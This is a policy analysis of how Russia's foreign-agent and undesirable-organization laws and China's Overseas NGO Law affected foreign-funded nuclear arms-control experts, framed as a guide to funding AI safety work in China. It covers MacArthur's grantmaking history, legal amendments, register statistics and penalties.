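# Russian and Chinese restrictions on foreign-funded experts, and what they mean for funding AI safety work in China

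## How Western foundations came to pay for security experts in Russia and China

Russia and China both control the money that foreign organizations may give to people and institutions there. Russia does this mainly through two laws. The 2012 foreign-agent law lets the state designate organizations, and later also individuals, as foreign agents if it says they act with foreign money or under foreign influence. The 2015 undesirable-organization law lets prosecutors ban a foreign organization outright. China's Overseas NGO Law, in force since 2017, puts foreign non-profits under police supervision. These laws cover far more than security research, but they also affect a fairly small group of experts on nuclear weapons and international security, some of whom had worked on grants from American foundations since the early 1990s.

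One claim is that the laws "hollowed out" these groups. If so, anyone who wants to pay for AI safety work in China (research, training and dialogue meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems) should expect trouble. Testing the claim requires knowing what existed before the laws and how much of it foreign money supported.

### What experts do for arms control

An expert community is the researchers, institutes, training programmes and regular meetings that maintain a country's knowledge of a policy field. In arms control, experts check what governments believe about weapons, among other things. For example, when President Reagan proposed a defence against ballistic missiles in March 1983, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov set up a committee of scientists in response. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the committee studied how well such defences would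 work and whether they would tempt either side to strike first.

Experts also supply policies before governments know they need them. The standard example is Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American programme that helped Russia and other former Soviet states dismantle and secure their weapons after 1991. In Benedict, Platz and Schlater's *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, Kennette Benedict, who ran the MacArthur Foundation's security programme from 1991 to 2005, traces the idea to analysts MacArthur had funded. Some of them discussed it with Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar around 1992, at a gathering that foundations had also paid for. Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* credits another foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, with the leading role in these introductions. Benedict was describing her former employer's successes, so she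 may overstate MacArthur's role. But in both accounts, foundations were funding the field years before anyone in Congress had a use for it.

Those analysts were American, but cooperation over Soviet weapons also needed Russians who understood the technical and legal questions and could discuss them with foreigners. Much of that discussion happens in track-two dialogues, where non-officials from different countries talk about matters their governments are negotiating or may later negotiate. The Nautilus Institute's *MacArthur Awards $13.4 Million to Study and Support Enhanced Nuclear Security* includes a statement in which MacArthur credits its early US–Soviet dialogues with helping arms control during the Cold War, though this is again a funder's view of its own grants.

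### Why Russian experts needed foreign money

The Soviet state employed all of the country's many nuclear specialists. Russia had no independent research institutions or private universities before 1992, according to *Remarks by John Slocum on the Foundation's Efforts* (Slocum, 2006), a talk Slocum gave while he worked for MacArthur. The new Russian state inherited a research establishment that he called overgrown and under-funded. Scientists emigrated or left science, and foreign travel was often unaffordable.

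American officials feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their expertise abroad. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (2010) leaves open whether that fear was overblown, but the fear prompted several US government programmes in the 1990s. Policy research had a less dramatic version of the same problem. Eugene Miasnikov, for example, worked on remote sensing of the ocean at a Soviet scientific production association until the end of 1991. In 1992, according to his biography, *Eugene Miasnikov, Ph.D*, he joined a small centre for arms control at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, where he stayed until 2016.

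Russian donors could not fill the gap because organized private giving barely existed. As late as 2005, the MacArthur Foundation's annual report on Russia listed a $120,000 grant to a Russian donors' forum, partly to improve public attitudes to philanthropy.

State funding did recover, at least for natural science. The MacArthur Foundation added $1.5 million to a network of university science centres, bringing its total support for them to more than $31.6 million. It noted then that the Russian government had sharply raised its science budget and had paid for 35 similar centres by itself. But a ministry that will fund a materials laboratory may not want to fund independent criticism of its nuclear policy, so the recovery of science budgets is weak evidence about who would have replaced the foundations in funding such criticism.

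### The first nuclear-policy organizations

Three organizations appear repeatedly in records from the 1990s. One is the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology's Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, which the physicist Anatoli Diakov has directed since 1991, according to the Belfer Center's *Anatoli Diakov*. The centre was part of a state institute but took foreign grants, including one from the John Merck Fund, an American family foundation, for research and advocacy on Russian nuclear policy (2000).

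The Carnegie Moscow Center opened in 1993 as a branch of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank separate from the Carnegie Corporation. The MacArthur and Starr foundations helped to pay for it, according to the endowment's *100 Years of Impact*. The centre met with suspicion from the start. Michael McFaul, an American who spent a year and a half there, recalled that "most of our interlocutors assumed we were CIA."

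Vladimir Orlov, a Russian newspaper reporter who had begun to cover nuclear smuggling, founded the third, the PIR Center (Center for Policy Studies in Russia), in 1994 around a journal, *Yaderny Kontrol* ("Nuclear Control"). Ministries and technical institutes had their own specialists, but those specialists had few places to argue in public. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Can a New Generation of Experts Restore Nuclear Security?* (2019) credits MacArthur and the Ford Foundation with crucial early support; the Corporation made its first grant to PIR in 2000. By then PIR was running seminars for Russian and Western specialists. It later published a 500-page textbook, the first academic book on nonproliferation in Russian, and from 2001 it held a yearly school for young diplomats, officers and scientists.

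In October 2000 PIR and the Carnegie Moscow Center held a conference in Moscow for more than 100 people. Alexander Pikayev, one of the organizers, said that ten years earlier the whole Russian nonproliferation community would have fit "in a single small room". The press release, *Carnegie Endowment and PIR Center Co-Sponsor International Non-Proliferation Conference in Moscow* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2000), thanks five American funders: the Carnegie Corporation, the W. Alton Jones Foundation, MacArthur, the John Merck Fund and the Ploughshares Fund.

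This community overlapped with the Russian state. The speakers at that conference included the minister of atomic energy and a deputy secretary of the Security Council. Alexei Arbatov, who co-chaired its advisory board, sat in the Russian parliament from 1993 to 2003. According to a biographical note in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he also held posts at a state academy institute and at the Carnegie Moscow Center at the same time. Foreign money paid for the journals, schools and meeting places that supplemented the state's own expertise.

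### MacArthur's record in Russia

MacArthur left the fullest accounts of any of these funders. It began making grants in the Soviet Union in 1991 and opened a Moscow office in 1992. The Moscow Times' *U. S. Grant Fund in Moscow* reported a plan to give away $3 million a year, with priority for the environment, health and population studies; security was not the reason for the office. Individuals could apply for help with research, writing and foreign travel (Center for Civil Society International, 1995, *MacArthur Foundation Funds Research, Foreign Travel by NIS Scholars*). From 1993 MacArthur made over 1,000 awards worth more than $14 million through its research and writing competition, and the largest group of winners worked on environment and energy.

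The bigger sums went to universities. By November 2010 the MacArthur Foundation had committed nearly $106 million to Russian higher education and $32 million to human rights, according to its *Grantmaking in Russia* (2010). Russia was its largest commitment outside the United States, at about $11 million a year, its president wrote in *Statement of Jonathan Fanton Regarding MacArthur's Registration in Russia* (2006). In 2014, its Russian office's last full year, MacArthur paid $5 million to 41 Russian organizations. The office closed in 2015, after Russian legislators proposed to list MacArthur as an undesirable organization.

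The MacArthur Foundation's retrospective, *Our Work in Russia*, puts its total giving in Russia at $107 million, in over 1,800 grants to more than 1,300 organizations and individuals. The foundation's July 2015 statement, reported in The Moscow Times' *MacArthur Foundation to Shut Moscow Branch, Cites Crackdown on NGOs*, puts the total at more than $173 million, and earlier totals do not settle which figure is right.

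| Date | Total | Stated coverage | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2006 | nearly $115 million | Russia and other post-Soviet states since 1992; over 2,300 grants | Slocum |
| November 2006 | more than $115 million | "in Russia" | Fanton |
| Undated | more than $140 million | work in Russia since 1992 | MacArthur Foundation |
| November 2010 | nearly $179 million | institutions and individuals in Russia since 1991 | MacArthur Foundation |
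| July 2015 | more than $173 million | grants since the Moscow office opened | The Moscow Times |
| Retrospective | $107 million | organizations and individuals in Russia, 1991–2015 | MacArthur Foundation |

The lowest figure must count a narrower set of grants. Slocum's 2,300 grants up to 2006 already exceed the retrospective's 1,800 for the whole period, and the 2010 sums for education and human rights alone come to $138 million. I can only guess at the reason, but the larger totals probably include recipients in other post-Soviet states and American intermediaries that spent the money on Russia. One such intermediary, the U.S. Civilian Research and Development Foundation in Virginia, had a single $10 million grant for Russian university centres. MacArthur does not spell this out, however, and geography does not explain how a running total could fall from $179 million to $173 million over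 five years in which the foundation kept making grants.

For nuclear policy the choice between the totals hardly matters, because security was such a small part of any of them. MacArthur's 2005 report lists current grants by field, most of them running for two or three years. Added up, the English-language lists come to roughly $33 million:

| Field | Current grants, 2005 report | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
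| Higher education and research | about $21.7 million | 65% |
| Human rights and rule of law | about $9.0 million | 27% |
| International peace and security | about $2.5 million | 8% |

The security list has five entries. The largest, $1.1 million ($1.278 million in the Russian text), went to a Russian-American advisory council with an address in Cambridge, Massachusetts. PIR received $650,000 over three years, and the Moscow physics institute's centre received $400,000. A nonproliferation centre in Sarov, a closed nuclear-weapons city, and a committee of scientists working on biological weapons shared the remaining $375,000. A few grants listed under other headings also involved security, such as $375,000 for a network of scholars of Russian security policy, but including them would not change the overall pattern much.

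So citing $107 million or $173 million as the amount Russia's nuclear experts lost overstates it many times over. Still, a grant that was small for MacArthur could be a large part of a grantee's budget. Without $217,000 a year, an organization like PIR might have no staff.

### China

Most Chinese security experts, by contrast, drew a salary from a state institute or university, and foreign foundations mainly added training and contact. Shen Dingli, a physicist, took his doctorate at Fudan University in 1989, spent the next two years on arms control at Princeton, and held an Eisenhower Fellowship in 1996, according to ChinaFile. The career of his Fudan colleague Wu Xinbo looks similar. An archived fellowship profile, *Xinbo Wu*, lists grants from the Ford Foundation, the Asia Foundation and China's education ministry, along with a visiting fellowship at the Brookings Institution. Ford and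 the Asia Foundation also had larger programmes in China, and by 2005 their Beijing offices had yearly budgets of over $9 million and $4 million respectively. However, The Foreign Service Journal (2005) describes their earlier work as education, professional training and the revival of the social sciences.

There were exceptions. Shen founded what Fudan University's *SHEN Dingli* calls China's first non-government-based arms control programme, although its home was a state university. The MacArthur Foundation's *Fudan University, Center for American Studies, Program on Arms Control* records five grants to it between 1994 and 1999, totalling $250,250. Of that, $190,000 was for general operations, which is institutional support. In 2009 Ford gave $100,000 to publish the journal *China Security* and a companion weekly, according to the Ford Foundation's *Chen Shi China Research Group*. These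 sums were small. One three-year grant to PIR was more than twice the total of MacArthur's five grants to the Fudan programme.

The Chinese organizations that did depend on foreign money were mostly grassroots NGOs. China Development Brief's *The Impact of Private Foundations on Domestic NGOs* (2011) reports that they had traditionally relied on it, but that it was already declining and the government tended to see it as infiltration. The evidence on security experts comes from a handful of careers and grants, so the contrast with Russia is a matter of degree. It suggests that a Russian institute that lost its foreign grants might close, whereas a Chinese professor would keep the post but lose the trips, visitors and joint projects.

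### How to recognize hollowing out

Hollowing out means a lasting loss in an expert community, not one bad year or the departure of one funder whom others replace. Five signs would show it, and for Russia the years before 2012 provide a rough baseline for each.

| Sign | What a loss would look like in evidence | Starting point in Russia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Grants for nuclear policy fall, and no other source pays for the same work | Several American foundations; about $2.5 million in current MacArthur security grants in 2005 |
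| Institutes | Organizations close, or survive in name and stop doing research | The Carnegie Moscow Center, PIR, the Moscow physics institute's centre and smaller groups |
| People | Specialists emigrate, retire or change field faster than new ones arrive | PIR's yearly school; a MacArthur-funded training programme at the physics institute |
| Independence of published work | Authors stop publishing findings that embarrass their own government | A *Yaderny Kontrol* article on missile technology that drew an angry call from the foreign ministry |
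| Contact with foreign colleagues | Joint projects, visits and track-two dialogues end, or only officially approved people attend | Meetings such as the Moscow conference of October 2000 |

Independence is the hardest of these signs to measure, because articles that nobody dared to write can't be counted. The best available test is to compare what the same people published before and after a law took effect. An institute can also lose its independence while the other signs show no decline. It might find Russian money, keep its staff and go on meeting foreigners, but publish nothing that a ministry would object to. Counting institutes would then show no loss, even though readers who wanted independent analysis had lost most of what they valued.

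Foundations also change priorities for their own reasons, so a loss of funding after 2012 does not prove that a law caused it. MacArthur's core work in Russia, for example, had moved away from nuclear policy before the foreign-agent law existed. By November 2010 the foundation described its Russian programme as two types of grant, one for universities and scholarship and the other for human rights, and said that it was reviewing its strategy. Its security grants had come from a separate programme and may have continued, and it later opened an exploratory initiative that included nuclear security.

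## Russia's foreign-agent law and the recipients of foreign money

The foreign-agent law puts its main burdens on the Russian who receives foreign money, not on the foundation that sends it. Russia enacted the first version, Law 121-FZ, on 20 July 2012, after months of protest over elections that many Russians thought were rigged. It applied only to non-commercial organizations that both received foreign funding and engaged in "political activity". Krupskiy gives a fuller history in *The Impact of Russia's "Foreign Agents" Legislation on Civil Society*. He spent a decade representing organizations listed as foreign agents in Russian courts, so he knows the practice well but is not neutral about it.

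### Why policy research met the second test

Any foreign grant met the first test. The second test covered much more than parties and elections. Taking part in a public event while receiving foreign money could be enough to be listed as a foreign agent, according to Krupskiy, and academic organizations had trouble for similar reasons.

Law 255-FZ replaced the earlier rules in 2022. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law has translated it as *On Control over Activities of Persons Under Foreign Influence*. The law's definition of political activity includes work on national defence and foreign policy that aims to influence what the state does. It also includes public debates and publishing opinions on government decisions. The definition applies whatever purpose an organization's charter states. A report advising Russia to accept new missile inspections would clearly qualify.

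The law exempts scientific work, but only if it does not conflict with Russia's "national interests". A paper on measuring plutonium in a sealed container might qualify, but it probably would not if it included a final chapter on what Russia should offer in negotiations. The exemption therefore gives arms-control researchers little protection, since advising governments is a large part of their job.

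A second exemption, for bodies that the state controls, matters more to them. It protects the Moscow physics institute's arms-control centre, which is part of a state institute, but not an independent organization such as PIR. The exemption covers only the institution, so the ministry can still list the people who work there as foreign agents.

### Listing, labels and reports

At first, organizations had to register themselves. Most refused, according to the human-rights group ADC Memorial, and in June 2014 Law 147-FZ gave the Justice Ministry the power to list an organization without its consent. Under the present rules, the ministry has ten working days to list someone it has identified, and then five more to tell them. The status begins the day after the entry appears on the ministry's website, so a person can become a foreign agent before being notified.

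A listed organization must label everything it publishes as part of the activities the law covers, as well as its letters to government bodies and universities. Its director must label personal publications on the same subjects. The organization must account for foreign money separately and have an auditor check its annual statements by 15 April. It must report on money every quarter, on activities and staff every six months, and on its audit and programmes every year. It must also publish a report on its activities twice a year. Together, these requirements amount to at least nine reports a year, not counting notices for new projects.

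Those notices may be the worst part for a research institute. It must submit each planned programme to the Justice Ministry before starting, and the ministry can forbid any of them, including a study of missile defence. If the institute goes ahead anyway, the ministry can ask a court to dissolve it.

An organization can appeal against its listing, but Krupskiy considers this right nearly meaningless because the criteria are too vague to argue against. A later case about reporting supports him. The Institute for Law and Public Policy and its director objected to the ministry's demand for quarterly filings even when nothing had changed, a duty that the law did not mention. The Supreme Court sided with the ministry in November 2025 and again, on appeal, in February 2026. The duty became law four months later, according to The Insider's *Российских «иноагентов» обязали отчитываться перед Минюстом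 об отсутствии изменений в их жизни*.

### How the law widened

The official Russian text of the law, *О контроле за деятельностью лиц, находящихся под иностранным влиянием* (2022), lists its amendments up to April 2025 and the earlier laws whose provisions it repealed. Most of the dates below come from those lists.

| Date | Law | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2012 | 121-FZ | Non-commercial organizations with foreign funding and political activity must register |
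| June 2014 | 147-FZ | The Justice Ministry may list them without their consent |
| November 2017 | 327-FZ | The label extends to foreign media outlets |
| December 2019 | 426-FZ | Individuals and some companies can count as "foreign media" |
| December 2020 | 481-FZ | A separate register opens for individuals engaged in political activity |
| July 2022, in force that December | 255-FZ | A single register; "foreign influence" replaces foreign money; bans on state funding and on teaching in state institutions |
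| July 2023 | 358-FZ | Outsiders must not help a foreign agent to break the rules |
| March 2024 | 42-FZ | Advertising restrictions |
| December 2024 | 520-FZ | Royalties, rent and interest must go into a special bank account |
| April 2025 | 89-FZ, 100-FZ | New grounds for listing; wider bans on education |
| October 2025 | 378-FZ | One earlier administrative offence is enough for a criminal case |
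| June 2026 | 215-FZ | Quarterly filings even when nothing has changed; faster access to bank records |

The 2022 law made the biggest difference. It defines foreign influence as support from a foreign source or other pressure, including "persuasion". Support includes scientific and technical help. A foreign source can be any foreign citizen, or a Russian who receives money from abroad, so a grant routed through a Russian intermediary still counts as foreign support.

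The second test became looser as well. Publishing material for the general public is now enough to meet it, even if the material is not political. On a literal reading, a physicist who takes advice from a colleague in Princeton and then posts an article online meets both tests. The ministry does not list every such physicist, but the law lets it choose which ones to list. Oleg Matveichev, a member of parliament who helped to write the law, said in an interview that Krupskiy quotes: "we can always declare a 'foreign agent' whoever we deem necessary."

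Foreign funding has since become rare among those listed. Oleg Sviridenko, a deputy justice minister, said that only 4% of the people and organizations listed in 2025 had any, according to Meduza's *Минюст России* (2026). The article also cites OVD-Info, a group that monitors political prosecutions, which found that 80% of new entries followed statements against the war or in support of Ukraine. Минюст России's *О реестре иностранных агентов* (2026), the justice ministry's announcement of 10 July, names three people and one association. The grounds it gives include spreading false information about government decisions, opposing the war and working with other foreign agents.

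The register includes scholars. The Justice Ministry added the political scientist Alexander Kynev, who studies Russia's regional governments, in February 2026, according to Радио Свобода's *В реестр "иноагентов" внесли политолога Александра Кынева*. It added the philosopher Marina Bykova in November, saying that she lived abroad and had dealt with undesirable organizations, according to Ведомости's *Минюст признал иноагентами канал «Бюро» и ресурс члена КПРФ «Красный темник»* (2026).

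### How many people and organizations are listed

As of 20 November 2026, the ministry's list contained 1,041 people and organizations. The ministry had added 1,304 and removed 263 of them, according to Life.ru's *Сумма штрафов для иноагентов в России превысила 14,8 млн рублей за год* (2026).

The list of foreign agents grew slowly until the law covered individuals. Wilson Center's *Russian "Foreign Agents" Scenario* counts 16 new entries in 2020, 113 in 2021, 188 in 2022 and 227 in 2023. Казарлыга's *Более 200 человек и организаций пополнили список иноагентов в 2025 году* gives the Justice Ministry's figures for the next two years, 163 in 2024 and 218 in 2025. Another 179 entries were added in 2026, up to 20 November.

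A person or organization can leave the register by showing that, for a year, they received no foreign support or did none of the activities the law covers. The ministry also removes people who die and organizations that dissolve. The total number of removals does not separate these cases, so it is not a sign of leniency.

### Fines and prison

According to *Foreign agents*, by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), the fine for a labelling offence since June 2025 has been 30,000 to 50,000 roubles for an individual and 300,000 to 500,000 roubles (roughly €3,000 to €5,000) for an organization. The same law lets courts try foreign agents in their absence for offences committed abroad.

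Total fines are modest and have both risen and fallen. Courts imposed more than 14.8 million roubles in fines between January and September 2026, up 72% on the same months of 2025, according to Sostav's *Роскомнадзор оштрафовал иноагентов почти на 15 млн рублей с начала года* (2026). The total for 2024 was higher, at over 17 million, according to Коммерсантъ's *РКН составил более 380 протоколов в отношении иноагентов в 2024 году*.

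Prison is the more serious threat. Until October 2025, prosecutors needed two administrative violations within a year to bring a criminal case. Now they need one, and the penalty for failing to report or breaking other duties is up to two years in prison, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Making It Easier to Prosecute ‘Foreign Agents’* (2025). Before the change took effect, OVD-Info calculated that it would put at least 168 people who already had one fine at risk of prosecution, The New Times (2025) reported.

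### A five-person institute in 2012 and in 2026

Suppose that a five-person non-profit institute in Moscow accepts an American grant for a public report on arms control.

In late 2012 the institute meets both tests and should register. It would then have to label the report, file accounts and pay for an audit. With a staff of five, this will take up a good deal of somebody's research time. Losing official contacts may hurt more, because Krupskiy writes that registration barred an organization from further cooperation with government agencies, and arms-control researchers need to talk to officials. The institute can still do the research, though, and the label does not apply to its staff in their other jobs. It also has alternatives to registering. It can ignore the law and see whether anyone enforces it, move the project to a state university, or set up a company, which the law does not yet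 cover. It can also return the grant, and then the law no longer applies.

By 2026 the same grant has much more serious consequences. Once the ministry has listed the institute as a foreign agent, the ministry can forbid the report in advance. The institute also cannot receive state or municipal funding, bid for state contracts or sit on a government advisory body. Accepting a foreign grant can therefore cut the institute off from the Russian money that might have replaced the grant. The institute cannot run courses either, so a yearly school like PIR's would have to close. If the report touches on military matters, collecting the information can itself be a ground for listing, and the Federal Security Service decides which topics count.

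The ministry puts the staff's names on a second register of "affiliated" people, which carries none of the main restrictions. It does not automatically treat them as foreign agents, but it can list any of them individually. If it lists the director, she can no longer teach at a state university or give public educational talks. Royalties from her textbook go into the special account, and she can collect the balance once she is off the register. After one fine for a late report, another mistake could lead to a criminal case.

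The institute can still get off the register by returning the money, but the conditions are stricter. It must send the money back within three months of being listed and show that it received no organizational, scientific or other help from a foreign source. A joint workshop with American physicists could count as such help, so the institute may have to stop working with foreign colleagues as well as give up its grant.

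Emigration has become harder too. In August 2026 Putin signed restrictions on registering a business, selling property, borrowing and using online government services. Башинформ's *Путин подписал пакет законов об ограничениях для иноагентов* (2026) reports that they cover foreign agents as well as people who hide abroad from punishment. 360.ru's *Путин подписал закон об ограничениях для иноагентов-релокантов* reports that they apply only to people living abroad who have committed an offence, such as neglecting a foreign agent's duties. On either account, a director who left Moscow without filing her reports could lose access to her savings.

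A sensible director in 2026 would probably turn the grant down before any of this began. No register would record that decision.

### Closing, refusing money and re-forming as a company

Good figures on how organizations responded are scarce. Krupskiy cites earlier research that found the foreign-agent label made it hard to raise money and to work with activists and officials, and that labelled organizations were at high risk of liquidation. He doesn't give the samples or methods of those studies, so the findings as he reports them can't show what share closed and what share gave up foreign grants.

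Partners may have kept away partly because of the stigma attached to the phrase "foreign agent". In polling after the 2012 law, 62% of Russians viewed the phrase negatively, and 39% thought it meant a spy.

Senator Vladimir Dzhabarov said in June 2026 that many legal entities listed as foreign agents had closed and in effect ceased to exist in Russia, according to Теляшев, in *Сенатор сообщил о сокращении числа иноагентов в России*. Dzhabarov gave no number and presented the closures as a success for the state. His account is compatible with the Wilson Center's report that non-profits and human-rights projects kept working inside and outside Russia despite the label.

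Until December 2022, an organization could be listed only if it received foreign money, so refusing that money protected it. Sviridenko's 4% shows that having no foreign money is no longer enough to avoid listing. It does not prove that refusal is useless, because nobody knows how many organizations the ministry left alone after they gave up their grants.

Organizations can also no longer avoid being listed as foreign agents by re-forming as companies. The ministry can now list an organization of any legal form, and it must list Russian companies founded by a foreign agent, even those founded before the founder was listed. In April 2026 it added two companies set up by Alexei Shevtsov, a former head of the town of Plyos whom it had listed six months earlier, according to Meduza's *Новые «иноагенты» — режиссеры Юрий Мамин и Юрий Тепляков* (2026).

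The case of the International Union of German Culture is more worrying for foreign funders. In 2017 its head, Heinrich Martens, argued that the law did not apply to it. The union ran cultural projects and stayed out of politics, and the Russian and German governments had both agreed to its funding. In autumn 2026 the ministry listed it anyway, along with a publishing company largely owned by the Martens family, according to The Insider's *Минюст внес в реестр «иностранных агентов» журналиста Курникова, союз российских немцев*. The Russian government's earlier agreement to the funding evidently did not protect the union from being listed.

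### The comparison with American law

The deputies who wrote the 2012 bill said that many countries had such laws, and pointed in particular to the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. The comparison has some basis. Both laws require registration and disclosure, and the Wilson Center acknowledges research that finds broad wording and stigma in the American law too.

The American act covers people who act on behalf of a foreign principal, such as a government, company or individual. The Russian law has never required the ministry to show that anyone acted for a foreign principal, which is why the Wilson Center describes a Russian foreign agent as an "agent of nobody".

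An American foundation that pays a nuclear-policy institute for a report, but leaves the conclusions to the institute, funds the work without directing it. That distinction should matter a great deal under the American test, but it made no difference under the Russian law of 2012, because the grant and the public report were enough to make the institute a foreign agent. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights found that the restrictions had no proper basis in law and were not "necessary in a democratic society", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

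The defence was most plausible in 2012, when the Russian law did at least concern foreign money. Putin still used a version of it in December 2025, when he said that foreign agents only had to disclose their funding and did not risk prison. Meduza pointed out that the criminal code provides for prison and that prosecutors actively use the relevant article. By June 2026 Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the lower house, was defending the newest restrictions on other grounds, saying that they protected Russia from people who had "betrayed their country" (Российская газета, *Путин ужесточил контроль за иностранными агентами*, 2026).

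## Russia's undesirable-organization law and the departure of the MacArthur Foundation

Unlike the foreign-agent law, the undesirable-organization law first targets the foreign funder. Once prosecutors have banned an organization, the law punishes Russians who keep working with it. A foreign agent can, at least on paper, keep its foreign grant if it files its reports, but no registration or audit makes it legal for a Russian partner to keep working with a banned foundation.

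### How prosecutors ban an organization

Putin signed the law, 129-FZ, on 23 May 2015. It applied to foreign and international non-governmental organizations whose activities threatened the foundations of the constitutional order, the country's defence capability or the security of the state. The Prosecutor General or a deputy designates organizations as undesirable in consultation with the foreign ministry. Four days after the signing, *Ustawa o „niepożądanych” organizacjach* (Domańska, 2015) noted that they do not need a court ruling to do so.

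In *Opinion on Federal Law of 23 May 2015 #129-FZ*, a legal analysis for a Council of Europe expert body, McBride (2015) found nothing in the law that requires prosecutors to ask an organization for its views before banning it. He expected most organizations to learn of a ban only when the state published it.

The consultation with the foreign ministry is a weak check. In May 2019 the ministry wrote to prosecutors about the Free Russia Foundation, an American group. It admitted that it lacked the information to call the foundation's work a threat, but said it wouldn't object to a ban if other agencies had that information. Prosecutors banned the foundation a month later, and a Moscow court upheld the ban without mentioning the letter. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Andrey Rylkov Foundation and Others v. Russia* (2024) describes this case and three similar ones. In one of those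 three, prosecutors complained that alumni of a French association's seminars favoured a "European model of democracy".

The court found all four bans unlawful because the law contained no explicit criteria and Russian judges had not seriously examined the prosecutors' reasons. The ruling probably changed little in Russia, which had ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022 and did not take part in the case. The court quoted a UN rapporteur, who reported in 2023 that in eight years no organization had been removed from the list or successfully challenged a ban.

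A banned organization must close its Russian offices and may not open new ones. It may not use Russian bank accounts, distribute its publications or run any project in the country, and the state blocks its website. A banned foundation therefore cannot close its Moscow office and keep making grants from abroad, because the grants would pay for forbidden projects and the Russians who received them could be prosecuted.

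### Penalties for taking part

The 2015 law punished people who took part in a banned organization's activities in Russia. Russia rewrote the penalties in mid-2021. The 2015 figures below come from McBride, and most of the 2021 figures come from the European Court's judgment.

| | May 2015 | Since mid-2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where taking part is an offence | In Russia | In Russia and abroad |
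| Fine for an individual | 5,000–15,000 roubles | Unchanged |
| Fine for an organization | 50,000–100,000 roubles | Unchanged |
| Earlier penalties needed for a criminal case | Two within a year | One for taking part; none for raising money or organizing |
| Prison for taking part | Two to six years | Up to four years |
| Prison for raising money | No separate offence | Up to four or five years |
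| Prison for organizing | Two to six years | Up to six years |

The shorter maximum sentence for taking part came with a lower threshold for prosecution. For raising money, the judgment gives a maximum of four years, while *Putin Signs Law Criminalizing Links To 'Undesirable' Organizations* and the EUAA's *Legislation on undesirable organisations and foreign agents* give five. People who stop voluntarily can avoid a criminal trial, as they could under the 2015 version.

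For researchers, the biggest change was the law's extension abroad. Since June 2021, the ban has covered Russians' involvement in a banned organization's work anywhere, even if they live abroad. Before then, a Russian could reasonably suppose that the law did not cover attending a banned organization's seminar in Berlin.

In August 2024, Russia extended the law to let prosecutors ban foreign or international organizations that foreign state bodies founded or hold a stake in. The law had previously covered only non-governmental organizations, which left some doubt about whether it applied to state universities and publicly funded exchange services.

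### MacArthur leaves on a recommendation

In 2006, long before the undesirable-organization law, a new Russian law required every foreign non-governmental organization to register again, and the government accepted MacArthur's application that November. Fanton reported that the office could continue to seek grantees, review proposals, hold meetings and oversee grantees' work. Russia's education ministry was a partner in much of the funding, so MacArthur probably had better official standing than most foreign funders.

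That standing did little to protect MacArthur nine years later, in July 2015, when the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, voted for a "patriotic stop-list" of 12 foreign organizations. Meduza's *Threatened with being labeled ‘undesirable,’ MacArthur Foundation to shutter its Moscow office* lists all 12. Seven were American: MacArthur, the Open Society Foundations, the National Endowment for Democracy, the National Democratic Institute, the International Republican Institute, Freedom House and the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation. Most of the others were Ukrainian or Polish.

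The senators asked the Prosecutor General's Office, the foreign ministry and the Justice Ministry to investigate the 12 organizations on the list, which did not itself ban them. The Moscow Times reported that those bodies had yet to decide. Without waiting for them, MacArthur announced on its website on 21 July that it would close its Moscow office, according to TASS's *US MacArthur Foundation to close its branch office in Moscow* (2015). Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, declined to comment on MacArthur's decision or the stop-list, saying "It's not our agenda" (Interfax's *Peskov refrains from commenting on MacArthur Foundation's decision to leave Russia* (2015)). The Moscow office ended its programme work in August.

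Julia Stasch, the foundation's president, blamed MacArthur's departure on the foreign-agent law and the new law, which she said together made it "all but impossible" for international foundations to work in Russia. She also took the stop-list as a sign that the government did not want MacArthur there. The World (2015) quotes another of her reasons for leaving, the possible risk to MacArthur's Russian staff in Moscow and to the Russian organizations that sought its money. They were more exposed to Russian prosecutors than the foundation itself, which is based in Chicago.

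The senators' case against MacArthur was much less specific. They considered the listed organizations' work a threat to national security, according to *MacArthur Foundation to close office in Russia over restrictive new laws* on Johnson's Russia List. The reports by Interfax and Meduza mention no grant or project that the senators objected to. Stasch replied that the foundation took no money from the US government and had never supported political activities. This did not answer the charge directly, since the law allowed bans on organizations that had neither taken government money nor supported political activities.

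Prosecutors do not seem to have banned the MacArthur Foundation after it left. The foundation's retrospective, written in 2016 or later, mentions only the senators' proposal. The European Court's judgment names several major funders that were on the register in April 2024, and MacArthur is not among them. But the judgment gives only examples from the register, and hundreds of pages of Russian announcements have followed, so this evidence is fairly good but not conclusive.

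### The funders that prosecutors did ban

Prosecutors banned the National Endowment for Democracy, which gets most of its money from the US Congress, in the same month as the stop-list. On 1 December 2015 they banned the Open Society Foundations, even though that network was privately funded and had a long record of supporting Russian science. Founded by George Soros, it had also supported higher education, human rights and the rule of law in Russia for more than two decades. Human Rights Watch, which reported the ban, itself received Open Society money for work outside Russia.

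Russian authorities also banned the U.S. Russia Foundation, which supported economic development and the rule of law. They cited, among other reasons, its grants to Russian NGOs and an entry ban that Russia itself had already imposed on the foundation's president, according to Interfax's *NGO U.S. Russia Foundation for Economic Advancement and Rule of Law*.

Prosecutors later banned at least four of the 12 organizations on the stop-list: the endowment, the Open Society Foundations, the Ukrainian World Congress in 2019 and Freedom House in 2024. MacArthur and Mott announced in July 2015 that they would stop funding work in Russia, so Russian institutes could no longer get new grants from them, just as if they had been banned.

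Russian courts have applied the law to links posted years before a ban. In October 2017 a Moscow prosecutor found a link to an Open Society website in an article that the Andrey Rylkov Foundation, a Russian health charity, had posted in June 2011, more than four years before the ban on Open Society. A court fined the charity 50,000 roubles, reasoning that the offence took place on the day the prosecutor opened the page. Another court fined a group of young journalists in the Altai region over a link that had been on their site since 1999 and no longer worked.

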